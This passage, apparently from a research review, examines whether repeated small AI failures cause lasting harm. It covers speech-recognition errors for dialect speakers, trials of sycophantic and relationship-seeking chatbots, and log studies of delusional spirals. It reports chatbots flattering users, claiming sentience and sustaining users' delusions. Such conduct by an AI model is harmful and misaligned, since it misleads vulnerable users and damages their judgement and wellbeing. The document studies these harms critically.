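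Self-consciousness is the only reaction that the experiment, the diary study and the survey all covered. In the survey, 27.4% of respondents named it as a problem, with shares ranging from 17.4% in Atlanta to 44.0% in Tucson. The Atlanta respondents were mostly Black, and their figure is almost the same as the one in six diary participants who felt self-conscious about changing their speech. These figures are consistent with the experiment, in which errors raised average self-consciousness among Black participants, because an average can rise when only a minority reacts strongly. That seems more likely than an equal effect on everybody, so a follow-up study should report how many people react as well as the average.

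#### Self-blame

Liang and Wassink found that people can know a system wasn't made for them and still feel at fault when it fails. A Tucson respondent described always asking "what am I doing wrong", but also said that it isn't the user's fault. An Atlanta respondent felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated". According to the researchers, people on the Gulf Coast expressed the most self-blame and were also the most likely to accept the technology and keep using it.

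The survey doesn't show how many people blame themselves, because this theme comes from open-ended answers. The closest count is the five of 30 in the diary study, who had all said beforehand that their own speech led to errors. Self-blame therefore seems to occur, but not typically. It could still matter a great deal for cumulative harm, since people who blame themselves have less reason to complain or switch products, so they may keep encountering errors for longer.

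Recruitment limits the survey too. Liang and Wassink enrolled 494 people and kept the 215 who fitted the target groups and had answered nearly every question, which favours people with something to say. In Atlanta they recruited at community centres and a conference of Black engineers, and in Miami Beach they recruited staff and students at one university. Tucson's results stand out on most measures but come from only 25 people, 20 of whom (80%) chose "stop using technology" as a way of coping.

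Another weakness is that the survey relied on recall. Respondents said what they do when a system fails but not how often it fails, and a vivid memory may reflect one incident or a hundred. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, many of whom surely raise their voices at their phones too. It therefore establishes that the work of adapting is widespread in these communities, but not how much more of it they do than mainstream speakers.

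Despite all this, most respondents still seemed to care whether the technology works, since 75.5% said they would give voice samples to help improve recognition and 63.3% said they would pay for a service that understood their dialect.

#### Adapting over time

In a three-week diary study by Bleakley and colleagues (2022), 11 people who stammer changed their wording in various ways to get around difficulties with smart speakers. The fixed structure of commands strongly affected how well interactions went. *Alexa, you're really stupid* (2022), a long-term study of families with a voice assistant, found that both children and adults became less likely over time to repeat themselves after a breakdown, but did not use any other strategy more often.

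Fewer repetitions could mean that the families had become skilled at recognizing hopeless requests, or that they had stopped bothering, which would be a loss. Both look the same in a count of repair attempts, so researchers would have to ask people what they had wanted the device to do.

### The dispute over microaggressions

Whether these errors add up to lasting harm depends partly on whether microaggressions between people do, which psychologists were already debating. Wenzel et al. cite research that links repeated microaggressions to depression, anxiety and high blood pressure, and suggest that errors by machines might have similar effects. Critics doubt that this research shows microaggressions cause such harm.

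The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld is the best-known critic of microaggression research. In *Microaggressions: Strong Claims, Inadequate Evidence* (2017), he found negligible support for five assumptions behind the research: that the concept is clear enough to study, that most members of minorities see the acts as negative, that the acts reflect prejudice and aggression, that researchers can measure them from the targets' reports alone, and that they damage mental health. He did not deny that subtle prejudice exists, but wanted microaggression training programmes suspended until the evidence improved.

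The objection that matters most for cumulative harm is that personality could explain the link between slights and poor mental health. A typical study asks people how many slights they have experienced and how they have been feeling. People prone to negative emotions may notice and remember more slights, and they also tend to report worse mental health. The two answers would then be correlated even if the slights had no effect.

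In *Microaggressions: Clarification, Evidence, and Impact* (2020), the clinical psychologist Monnica Williams replied by arguing that the concept is clear enough and that the people on the receiving end are well placed to recognise the acts. Williams also cited evidence that white people who say they would be likely to commit microaggressions score higher on measures of prejudice. After adjusting for negative emotionality, a personality trait, Williams and colleagues had found that microaggressions were still associated with symptoms of anxiety, stress and trauma among African Americans.

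That finding is good evidence against the claim that personality explains the whole correlation, but weaker evidence of causation. Someone who is already depressed may recall more slights, and people who meet many slights often also face larger kinds of discrimination, which could cause most of the harm. Adjusting for one trait doesn't rule out either possibility.

Errors by voice assistants allow a cleaner test than slights between people. In the experiment by Wenzel et al., the researchers controlled how many errors each participant met, so nobody had to remember them, and random assignment spread anxious people across both conditions. A voice assistant also has no hidden hostility for anyone to detect or imagine, yet Black participants still reacted to its errors. Lilienfeld's objections about memory and personality therefore apply only weakly to this result. The experiment doesn't address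 his doubt about lasting damage to mental health, because it ended within about an hour.

Experiments show that errors cause a reaction, but they don't track it over time. Studies that follow people's long-term health can't isolate what causes changes in it. Connecting the reaction to long-term health would take a *dose-response* study, which compares outcomes at several levels of exposure.

#### What a dose-response study would need

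With only a high and a low error rate, researchers can't tell whether damage grows in proportion to errors, starts at a threshold, or fades as people get used to the errors. They would need at least three rates, assigned at random, and weeks of use at each.

The researchers would also have to measure how many errors each participant actually encounters. Someone assigned to a 20% error rate who switches to a "white voice", or stops asking for music, will encounter fewer errors than planned. Recordings like those Mahmood and colleagues made would reveal this adaptation, and the researchers could treat it as an outcome too. They would need to measure mood and self-esteem before the study, during it and some weeks after the errors stopped, since only the last measurement can distinguish lasting harm from short-lived effects. The first questionnaire should also cover participants' negative emotionality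 and past experience of being misheard, before the study's errors can influence their answers.

The biggest practical obstacle is sample size. Lasting effects are probably much smaller than the reactions Wenzel et al. measured minutes after the errors. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about 390 people in each. To detect that errors affect Black users 0.2 standard deviations more than white users, it needs about 780 people in each of four groups, or about 3,100 in total, compared with 108 in the experiment. Measuring the same people repeatedly would reduce these numbers, but the study would still need far more than 108 people.

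Deliberately making an assistant worse for people who already get the most errors would be hard to defend ethically if the researchers expected it to hurt them. They could reduce errors instead. Mengesha and colleagues suggest speech models trained on an individual user's voice, and researchers could give such a model to a random half of the volunteers immediately and to the rest some months later. If repeated misrecognition does lasting damage, the people who got the better recogniser first should feel less self-conscious, change their speech less and use the device for more things, and the others should begin to catch up once they have it too.

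## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

Several research teams have paid people to talk to a chatbot for weeks while varying how the chatbot behaved. Such trials can show whether an effect lasts and whether it grows, which the single video call in the experiment by Wenzel et al. could not.

Participants answer a baseline survey about matters such as loneliness. The researchers then assign them at random to different versions of the chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants come back for a fixed number of sessions and answer the same questions after each session or each week. Over three weeks some of them will fall ill, change jobs or quarrel with a friend, but random assignment should make these events about equally common in every group.

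### A lasting gap and a widening gap

Researchers usually analyse the repeated answers with a regression of roughly this form:

score = a + b·G + c·t + g·(G × t) + u + noise

G is 1 for people in the group of interest and 0 for people in the comparison group, t is the number of sessions since the first, and u is the person's own usual level. The comparison group starts at a and changes by c per session. The gap between the groups is b at the first session and b + g·t after t more sessions. The gap therefore changes by g per session, which statisticians call the interaction of condition and time.

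Suppose a flattering chatbot immediately lowers people's satisfaction with their friends by 0.3 points. If g is 0, the gap between the groups is still 0.3 at the twelfth session. That lasting effect may well matter, but twelve sessions have left people no worse off than one did. If the gap widens by 0.02 points per session, it reaches 0.52 by the twelfth, so repetition has added 0.22 points. A change that appears equally in both groups (c) doesn't count as an effect of the condition, since people may be getting used to chatbots or to the questionnaire.

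A steady gap doesn't always rule out accumulation, because damage that partly fades between sessions levels off, perhaps before the first measurement. If each session adds one unit and half of the total carries over to the next, the damage is 1.88 units after the fourth session, close to its ceiling of 2. A trial with four sessions a week and a survey at the end of each week would record gaps of 1.88, 1.99 and 2.00 over three weeks. The researchers would reasonably describe the effect as constant, although it had nearly doubled during the first week.

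A widening gap is also harder to detect than a steady one. Suppose a gap grows from 0.1 standard deviations after the first week to 0.2 after the third, and people's answers in those two weeks correlate at 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting the growth, a trial would need about 940 people in each group, compared with about 390 to detect a steady gap of 0.2 in a single survey. Few trials are that large, so failing to find a widening gap is often weak evidence that there isn't one.

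### Sycophancy as a repeated small fault

AI researchers use *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with users when agreement isn't warranted. It resembles the opposite of undervaluing, since the system keeps rating a person's views and plans slightly too high. The worry is about someone who hears every week that they were right and their sister was wrong, even though any one of those replies may look like kindness.

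In the fourth of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots used the same OpenAI model. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks, so anyone who completed the trial had at least 84 turns.

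Participants chose from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which the user might be making a mistake, because uncritical support could do damage there. The results may therefore overstate the effect of flattery about harmless matters.

People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (a Cohen's d of 0.19). It appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so it was a level effect. However, the researchers measured this preference weekly, so the effect may have built up over the several conversations before the first measurement.

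The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The researchers had preregistered this outcome as exploratory. The difference is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people.

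These two averages don't show whether the gap in satisfaction widened. They also can't show whether flattery made people less satisfied or the neutral chatbot made them more satisfied. The group with no chatbot would be the natural comparison, but it answered only the first and last surveys, so it can't show how satisfaction changes from week to week without AI.

People did feel increasingly understood by both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbot, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. The researchers deleted the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot had no more information about a person in the last session than in the first. The increase must therefore have come from changes in the people, who may have become more attached or learned how to get a good answer. The difference between the two slopes may be less certain than it looks, because the regression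 allowed for differences in people's usual levels but not in their individual rates of change.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the margin was only 0.13. This narrower margin statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. But the researchers randomised only which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt. Someone who had a disappointing week with friends would probably rate them as less understanding and also report less satisfaction, so the two measures could be correlated without one causing the other.

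Twelve conversations in the three-week trial didn't produce obviously larger effects than a single conversation did in another of the five studies. In that study, 592 people discussed a problem once with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (d = 0.26). The three-week trial used different questions, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable.

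The paper argues that even small effects on individuals could add up to large consequences across hundreds of millions of users. That may be true, but it concerns the sum of effects across users and gives no reason to think that a long-term user is worse off than a new one.

User ratings are unlikely to expose sycophancy. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one to continue with, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. People who are flattered have less reason to complain or switch products than people who are misheard.

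Commercial assistants with memory may flatter more than the chatbots in this trial. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an assistant becomes more agreeable as its profile of a user grows, a trial that resets the history would miss the increase.

### Gaps that narrow and gaps that widen

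A larger trial shows change over time more clearly, because it measured many outcomes and found that they moved in different directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself.

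They did this with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Multiplying the pattern by a larger number made the chatbot warmer, and multiplying it by a negative number made it colder and more formal. The trial used five multipliers between −1 and +1. The chatbot's manner stayed steady even if a user asked it to change, so people received the level of warmth they had been assigned. The researchers also randomly and separately assigned whether each person discussed emotional matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

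The table shows three gaps between groups, in points on scales from 0 to 100. The first covers sessions 1 to 20, and the other two cover weeks 1 to 4.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | 11 | 4 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | Emotional minus political topics | 7.2 | 10.1 |
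| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | Emotional minus political topics | 4.2 | 9.3 |

The first row fits the regression above almost exactly. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the others rose by 0.19, so the gap between them narrowed by 0.36 points per session. At that rate, an initial gap of 11 points shrinks to about 4 after 19 more sessions. A one-session test would have overestimated the lasting appeal of a friendly manner nearly threefold.

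The other two rows show the widening that would suggest accumulation. However, talking about one's feelings isn't a fault in the system, and relying on a chatbot more isn't necessarily harmful.

The outcome closest to a harm was separation distress, which the researchers measured by asking people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised it by 6 points on average, and the difference grew over the month. But distress rose mainly in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good, so the last answer was partly a reaction to the end of the trial. In an eight-week trial, the rise might have come in week eight.

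Kirk and colleagues interpret the month's results as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", in which people came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, which they call a signal of dependency. But 23% is lower than the 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%.

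The comparison between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. For people who combined a relationship-seeking chatbot with emotional topics, it was one more person in every 11. These are short-term patterns in questionnaire answers, though, and the researchers didn't diagnose anyone with an addiction.

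Attachment was highest when the chatbot's warmth was set to a strength of about 0.5, and lower at 1, where the chatbot seemed to put people off. A trial that compared only a neutral chatbot with the warmest one would have underestimated the effect of moderate warmth. A trial of errors could have the same problem if people who encounter many errors stop relying on the system while people who encounter a few keep using it.

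Varying the number of sessions is another way to look for accumulation. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 people who talked to a chatbot only once and answered a survey about a month later. After a month of conversations, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with a relationship-avoiding one. After a single conversation, the two groups showed no significant difference. This suggests that repetition matters, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them, and people willing to sign up for weeks of daily conversations may be different to begin with.

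Participants' sense of being understood grew over three weeks in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues but fell by 1.7 points a week in the British trial, and fell faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. The British trial used an older, smaller model, and its measure also covered feeling connected to the chatbot. Whatever the reason for the difference, generalising either trend to all chatbots would be unwise.

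#### Closeness that grows in every group

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind tested whether personalised models have stronger effects over time. The trial lasted only five days, and each day participants talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. In one group, the chatbot received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. In another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and in the control group it received no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

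Participants felt closer to the chatbot with every session, at about the same rate in all three groups. In the regression, c was clearly above zero and g was not, so personalisation didn't speed up the growth. The trial can't show what caused the growth, because every participant talked to a chatbot, and meeting anything daily for a week might produce some familiarity.

After the first session, advice uptake, or how far people said they accepted the chatbot's suggestions, was lower in both personalised groups than in the control group (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire profile). It then rose in all groups, and fastest in the profile group, whose gap with the control group had roughly halved by the fifth session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found it intrusive when a chatbot they had just met already knew about them. This can't fully explain the result, because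 the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember in the first session. The lower uptake in that group probably came from the chatbot's instructions to personalise.

The gap between the groups widened only in how much personal information people disclosed. Software counted the pieces of personal information in each person's messages, and the count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. The two groups rated their conversations as equally intimate, so people may have been telling the chatbot more without noticing. The result was exploratory, and the difference came to less than half an extra disclosure by the fifth day. If it continued for a year, however, it would be an example of the accumulation Li and colleagues describe, in which separate details become revealing once someone combines them.

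A long trial needs both surveys and message logs, because a survey alone would not have shown this change and message logs alone would not have shown the growing closeness.

### Loneliness and wellbeing

The trials have mostly found that the chatbot versions they compared had no effect on loneliness, depression or the ability to cope. These outcomes are more serious than feeling close to a chatbot, which is not in itself harmful.

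The British trial produced the most precise estimate. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Any average effect was therefore probably less than a quarter of the size researchers conventionally call small. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the interval was −0.02 to 0.10.

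Participants with the warmer chatbots probably also received more flattery, yet their social health was no worse. In a separate test of the model, making it more relationship-seeking raised its sycophancy scores from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, although the trial used a narrower range. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about satisfaction with social interactions, which may respond faster than loneliness does. They likewise found that flattery affected general emotional wellbeing no differently from the other styles.

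People who spent the month discussing their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group had about the same emotional health as people who had talked to a chatbot only once, while the political group was better off. The gap between topics may therefore reflect a benefit from the political conversations rather than harm from the emotional ones. The comparison with the single-session trial is less reliable than the one between topics, because people were not assigned to that trial at random.

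Akbulut and colleagues measured self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can deal with what comes up. Neither kind of personalisation changed it over the five days. All three groups used a chatbot, so this result doesn't show whether taking advice from AI every day makes people less confident in themselves.

#### Companion chatbots against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group without AI. The researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They checked participation through screenshots, and the 155 people who finished took part on an average of 6.6 days a week.

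Loneliness and social health didn't differ significantly between the groups at any point. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had roughly a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. It is good evidence against a large change in three weeks, but little evidence about a small one.

The groups differed for a time on one outcome, how much they wanted company or someone to talk to. On a five-point scale, the Replika users averaged 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for the word-game players. By day 21 there was no significant difference, whereas a harm that accumulated would be expected to grow. The earlier differences may also be partly luck, because the researchers compared the groups on five outcomes at three or four times each, and about one such comparison in 20 comes out significant by chance. It is also unclear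 whether wanting more company is a harm, since it could lead someone to ring a friend.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. People who attributed more humanlike qualities to the chatbot also said that it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), usually for the better. But the researchers didn't randomise how human the chatbot seemed, and people enthusiastic about a chatbot may give high answers to both questions. They found no such relationship on the separate scale of social health, so asking people whether a system has affected them is evidently not the same as measuring whether it has.

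#### Why heavier use is weaker evidence

The most alarming results from long trials concern heavier users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 people, in a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned people to a text or voice chatbot and to different kinds of conversation. Their updated analysis found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

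Only the first of these results is based on random assignment, because the researchers assigned each person a version of the chatbot but let participants choose how long to use it. If lonely people used it for 20 minutes a day and others for five, the heavy users would be lonelier at the end of the month even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness, because they were lonelier at the start.

Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes only part of the problem. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also spend more evenings with the chatbot. The baseline survey would not have captured this, so the analysis would link the extra hours to the increase in loneliness.

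PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes a 12-month survey in which people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and heavier use also came before greater isolation. The link that Fang and colleagues found could therefore run in either direction or both. To find out how much of the link is due to chatbot use, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, such as by giving some people a daily limit.

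### Trials that vary errors

These trials all varied a chatbot's manner, its memory or the form of the conversation, but none controlled how often the chatbot made mistakes. Varying sycophancy comes closest, because supporting a bad plan is a kind of error, but Ibrahim and colleagues controlled how much the chatbot agreed with people, not how often it was wrong to agree.

Researchers have varied errors directly in experiments that last one session, including those by Wenzel et al. and Anthis et al. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports another, in which an unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 61% of the time after several trials, although they rated it as much less reliable than a helpful one. *Missing Pieces* (2024) describes a longer trial, in which gig drivers used a tool on seven days over two weeks to get recommendations on which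 hours to work. That trial measured how trust changed, but it varied how the tool displayed its uncertainty rather than its errors. No published trial seems to have given people different rates of small errors and followed them for weeks.

The trials of style can't fill this gap, partly because their participants encounter the treatment much more often than they would encounter occasional errors. A warm or flattering manner affects nearly every reply, so a person is exposed to it about 84 times in 84 turns. A chatbot that made a small mistake in 5% of its replies would make about four mistakes in that many turns. To match the exposure of somebody who has used a voice assistant for years, a trial of misrecognition would need many more interactions or a higher error rate than most people encounter.

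People also work around errors, which they have no reason to do with a friendly chatbot they like. When a device mishears them, they change their voice, ask for less or give up. The trials gave participants little opportunity to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues set the number of sessions and paid a bonus for completing all 12, which 84% of the people with a chatbot did. This kept the groups comparable and made the results easier to interpret. In a trial of errors, the same arrangement would keep people talking to a system that many of them would otherwise have abandoned. The trial could therefore overstate their exposure in daily life, and it would hide one of the main effects of errors, which is that people stop using the system.

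## Usage logs, follow-up surveys and case reports

Outside a trial, people aren't paid to keep using a chatbot, so they can stop as soon as they are dissatisfied. Records of ordinary use capture that choice, and they can cover more people and longer periods than the trials have. But users weren't randomly assigned to groups, so heavy and light users may have differed from the start.

### Counting people or messages

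How common a problem looks depends on what one counts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates, for each of three signs of distress, the share of ChatGPT users active in a given week who show it and the share of messages in which it appears.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
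| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of people is larger because someone can show a sign in one message and spend the rest of the week asking about recipes. The two figures are related as follows:

share of messages / share of users = a × b

Here a is the share of affected people's messages that show the sign, and b is how many messages they send relative to the average user. For emotional reliance, the left side is 0.2. The published figures are therefore consistent with affected people writing as much as the average user and showing the sign in one in five messages, but they could also be writing four times as much and showing it in one in 20.

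The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three rows can't be added up either, since some people are counted in more than one row.

OpenAI warns that detecting such rare signs means accepting some false alarms. These can inflate the user figure more than the message figure. If a detector wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, and users sent 35 messages a week on average, the mistakes would make up a tenth of the messages flagged for psychosis or mania. But if one flag were enough to count a person, the same mistakes would add about 0.035% of users to the count, half of the reported share.

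For cumulative harm, the most important missing number is how many people show a sign week after week. If the same 0.15% of users showed emotional reliance every week, 0.15% would be affected all year. If it were a random 0.15% each week, about 7.5% of regular users would be affected at some point in the year, mostly for a single week. OpenAI could presumably work this out, since it already has to link messages to people to count weekly users.

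According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company now also links conversations because some risks become clear only across several of them. A model writes short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries cover only acute danger of this kind, so repeated minor errors, such as misheard names, would not trigger one even if they continued for a year.

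### One conversation at a time

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe false things, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

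Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. At the 8% rate, someone who asked Claude about their relationship once a week would have about four such conversations a year.

That last figure is only an average, because the researchers scored each conversation separately and didn't track users across them. The 0.076% has the same problem, since it could come from many people having one severe conversation each or from a few people having one every week. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances compound, because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in situations that reflect it. This is plausible, but testing it would require following the same users across conversations.

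The researchers also searched for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In the second group, people had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted, then expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, since someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. User ratings don't reliably reveal the missing cases, because conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of approving ratings than average.

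### Following the same users for months

Microsoft's logs show individual change more directly. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, linked the conversations of 11,905 people who used the chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, identifying them by logins and cookies. Over those six months, messages to Copilot became longer and the tasks more complex. Most of this change came from new users who differed from the earlier ones, rather than from people learning to use the chatbot. Individual users changed only about a third as much as the whole population did.

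People who went on to use Copilot on many days were already bringing more complex and more professional tasks early on, and completing more of them. Success may therefore keep people using a chatbot. If so, the logs would be subject to *selective dropout*, the bias that arises when the people who leave differ from those who stay.

If a voice assistant fails 80 users 5% of the time and another 20 users 30% of the time, its average error rate is 10%, assuming they all use it equally often. If 15 of those 20 stop using it, the average falls to about 6.5%, although the assistant has not improved for anyone. An evaluator could detect this by reporting early error rates separately for users who left and users who stayed.

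Even with linked logs, it is hard to tell who has left. Someone whose last conversation was in August may have given up on Copilot or gone on holiday. The measure of success was also weak. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time. In a second dataset, many "incomplete" conversations came from users who had no task and only wrote something like "Hi".

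That second dataset, WildChat, is public and widely used in research, but it identifies people only by a coded form of their internet address. After Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that many people seemed to share, 2.5 million conversations remained from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each. Most of these addresses therefore have too few conversations to show a trajectory. A household may also share one address, and one person may use several.

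### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller collection that covers in depth the chatbot use of 19 people who reported psychological harm from it. They or their families provided the logs, many through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Conversations averaged about 82 messages, but the median was 14, so a few very long conversations account for most of the text.

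The researchers kept each person's conversations together but scored the messages one by one. A language model read each message with the three before it and applied a list of 28 codes. The model labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. The researchers also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average.

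Romance may make conversations longer, or longer conversations may give romance more time to come up. The analysis also doesn't follow people from one conversation to the next, so it doesn't show whether a person's sixth month was worse than their first. And because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions, they can't tell which chatbot behaviours distinguish harmful use from harmless use.

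#### Who influenced whom

The chatbots may have drawn these people into delusions, or the people may have brought their delusions with them. The second possibility is *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) addressed it by modelling the order of messages in the logs of 19 people from the same project. In the model, each delusional message adds to an influence that fades with every turn, much like damage that partly carries over from day to day. The user and the chatbot can each influence their own later messages and the other's.

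The model predicted the messages significantly better when it included chatbots' influence on users. A chatbot message kept about 42% of its direct influence on the user after one further turn and about 1% after five. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longer, with half remaining after 2.5 turns. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tended to cause sudden rises in delusional talk, while chatbots kept it going.

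This makes a purely one-way explanation less likely, but timing is weaker evidence than an experiment. Someone who hasn't slept might raise a strange idea, get an encouraging reply and continue all evening. The order of messages would suggest that the reply had influenced them, even if they would have continued anyway. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the experiment needed to settle the question would be unethical. Their model also measures time in turns, treating a one-minute pause the same as a one-week pause, so it can describe how a conversation spirals but not whether the person recovers between conversations.

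### A year with Character.ai

Surveys can cover people's lives outside the chat. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.ai, then surveyed 439 of them (37.1%) again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. Six other questions measured well-being.

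Most of the 743 people who dropped out had left Prolific, the paid survey site where the researchers had recruited them, so the researchers could not contact them. That is less worrying than if all 743 had refused. But the people who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively then, which makes the published averages easy to misread. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second.

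The researchers used a method called a Heckman correction to allow for dropout:

1. They estimated each person's chance of returning from their first survey and their record of approved tasks on Prolific.
2. They converted this chance into a correction term, which is larger for people who were unlikely to return. It is about 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance and 1.4 for someone with a 20% chance.
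3. They added the term to the equations for well-being, so that it could absorb differences associated with returning.

The method depends on assumptions about people's unmeasured reasons for dropping out. If someone left because a chatbot relationship went badly halfway through the year, their first survey would show little sign of it.

Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The researchers scored them zero for all three kinds of engagement, then repeated the analysis with only the 331 who still used chatbots and got consistent results. Zero fairly describes their use, but it treats someone who got bored the same as someone who quit because the chatbot was hurting them. If the second person was still unhappy at the end of the year, the analysis would associate that unhappiness with not using chatbots.

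#### From companionship to lower well-being

Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbot companionship replaces time with other people. In their data, people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. Intensive users at that point spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

The association along this path is small. If one person's use at the second survey was a standard deviation higher than another's, the model predicts that their well-being would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact. That is a tenth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. The paper's estimates also cast doubt on its claim that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being. For intensity of use, the estimated association through contact is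 −0.02, while the remaining association is −0.06, which is larger but not statistically significant.

The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being. As with the heavier users in the trial by Fang and colleagues, respondents may have turned to chatbots because they already saw fewer people and felt worse. That would produce the same three associations.

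In a sensitivity test, Zhang and colleagues replaced people's chatbot use at the second survey with simulated values between their first and second answers. Use was still associated with lower well-being, but the association weakened as the simulated values moved closer to the first answers. Reverse causation would produce this weakening, because unhappiness at the end of the year can't have caused chatbot use at the beginning. A real effect of recent use that fades quickly would also produce it.

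### Four weeks with a new chatbot

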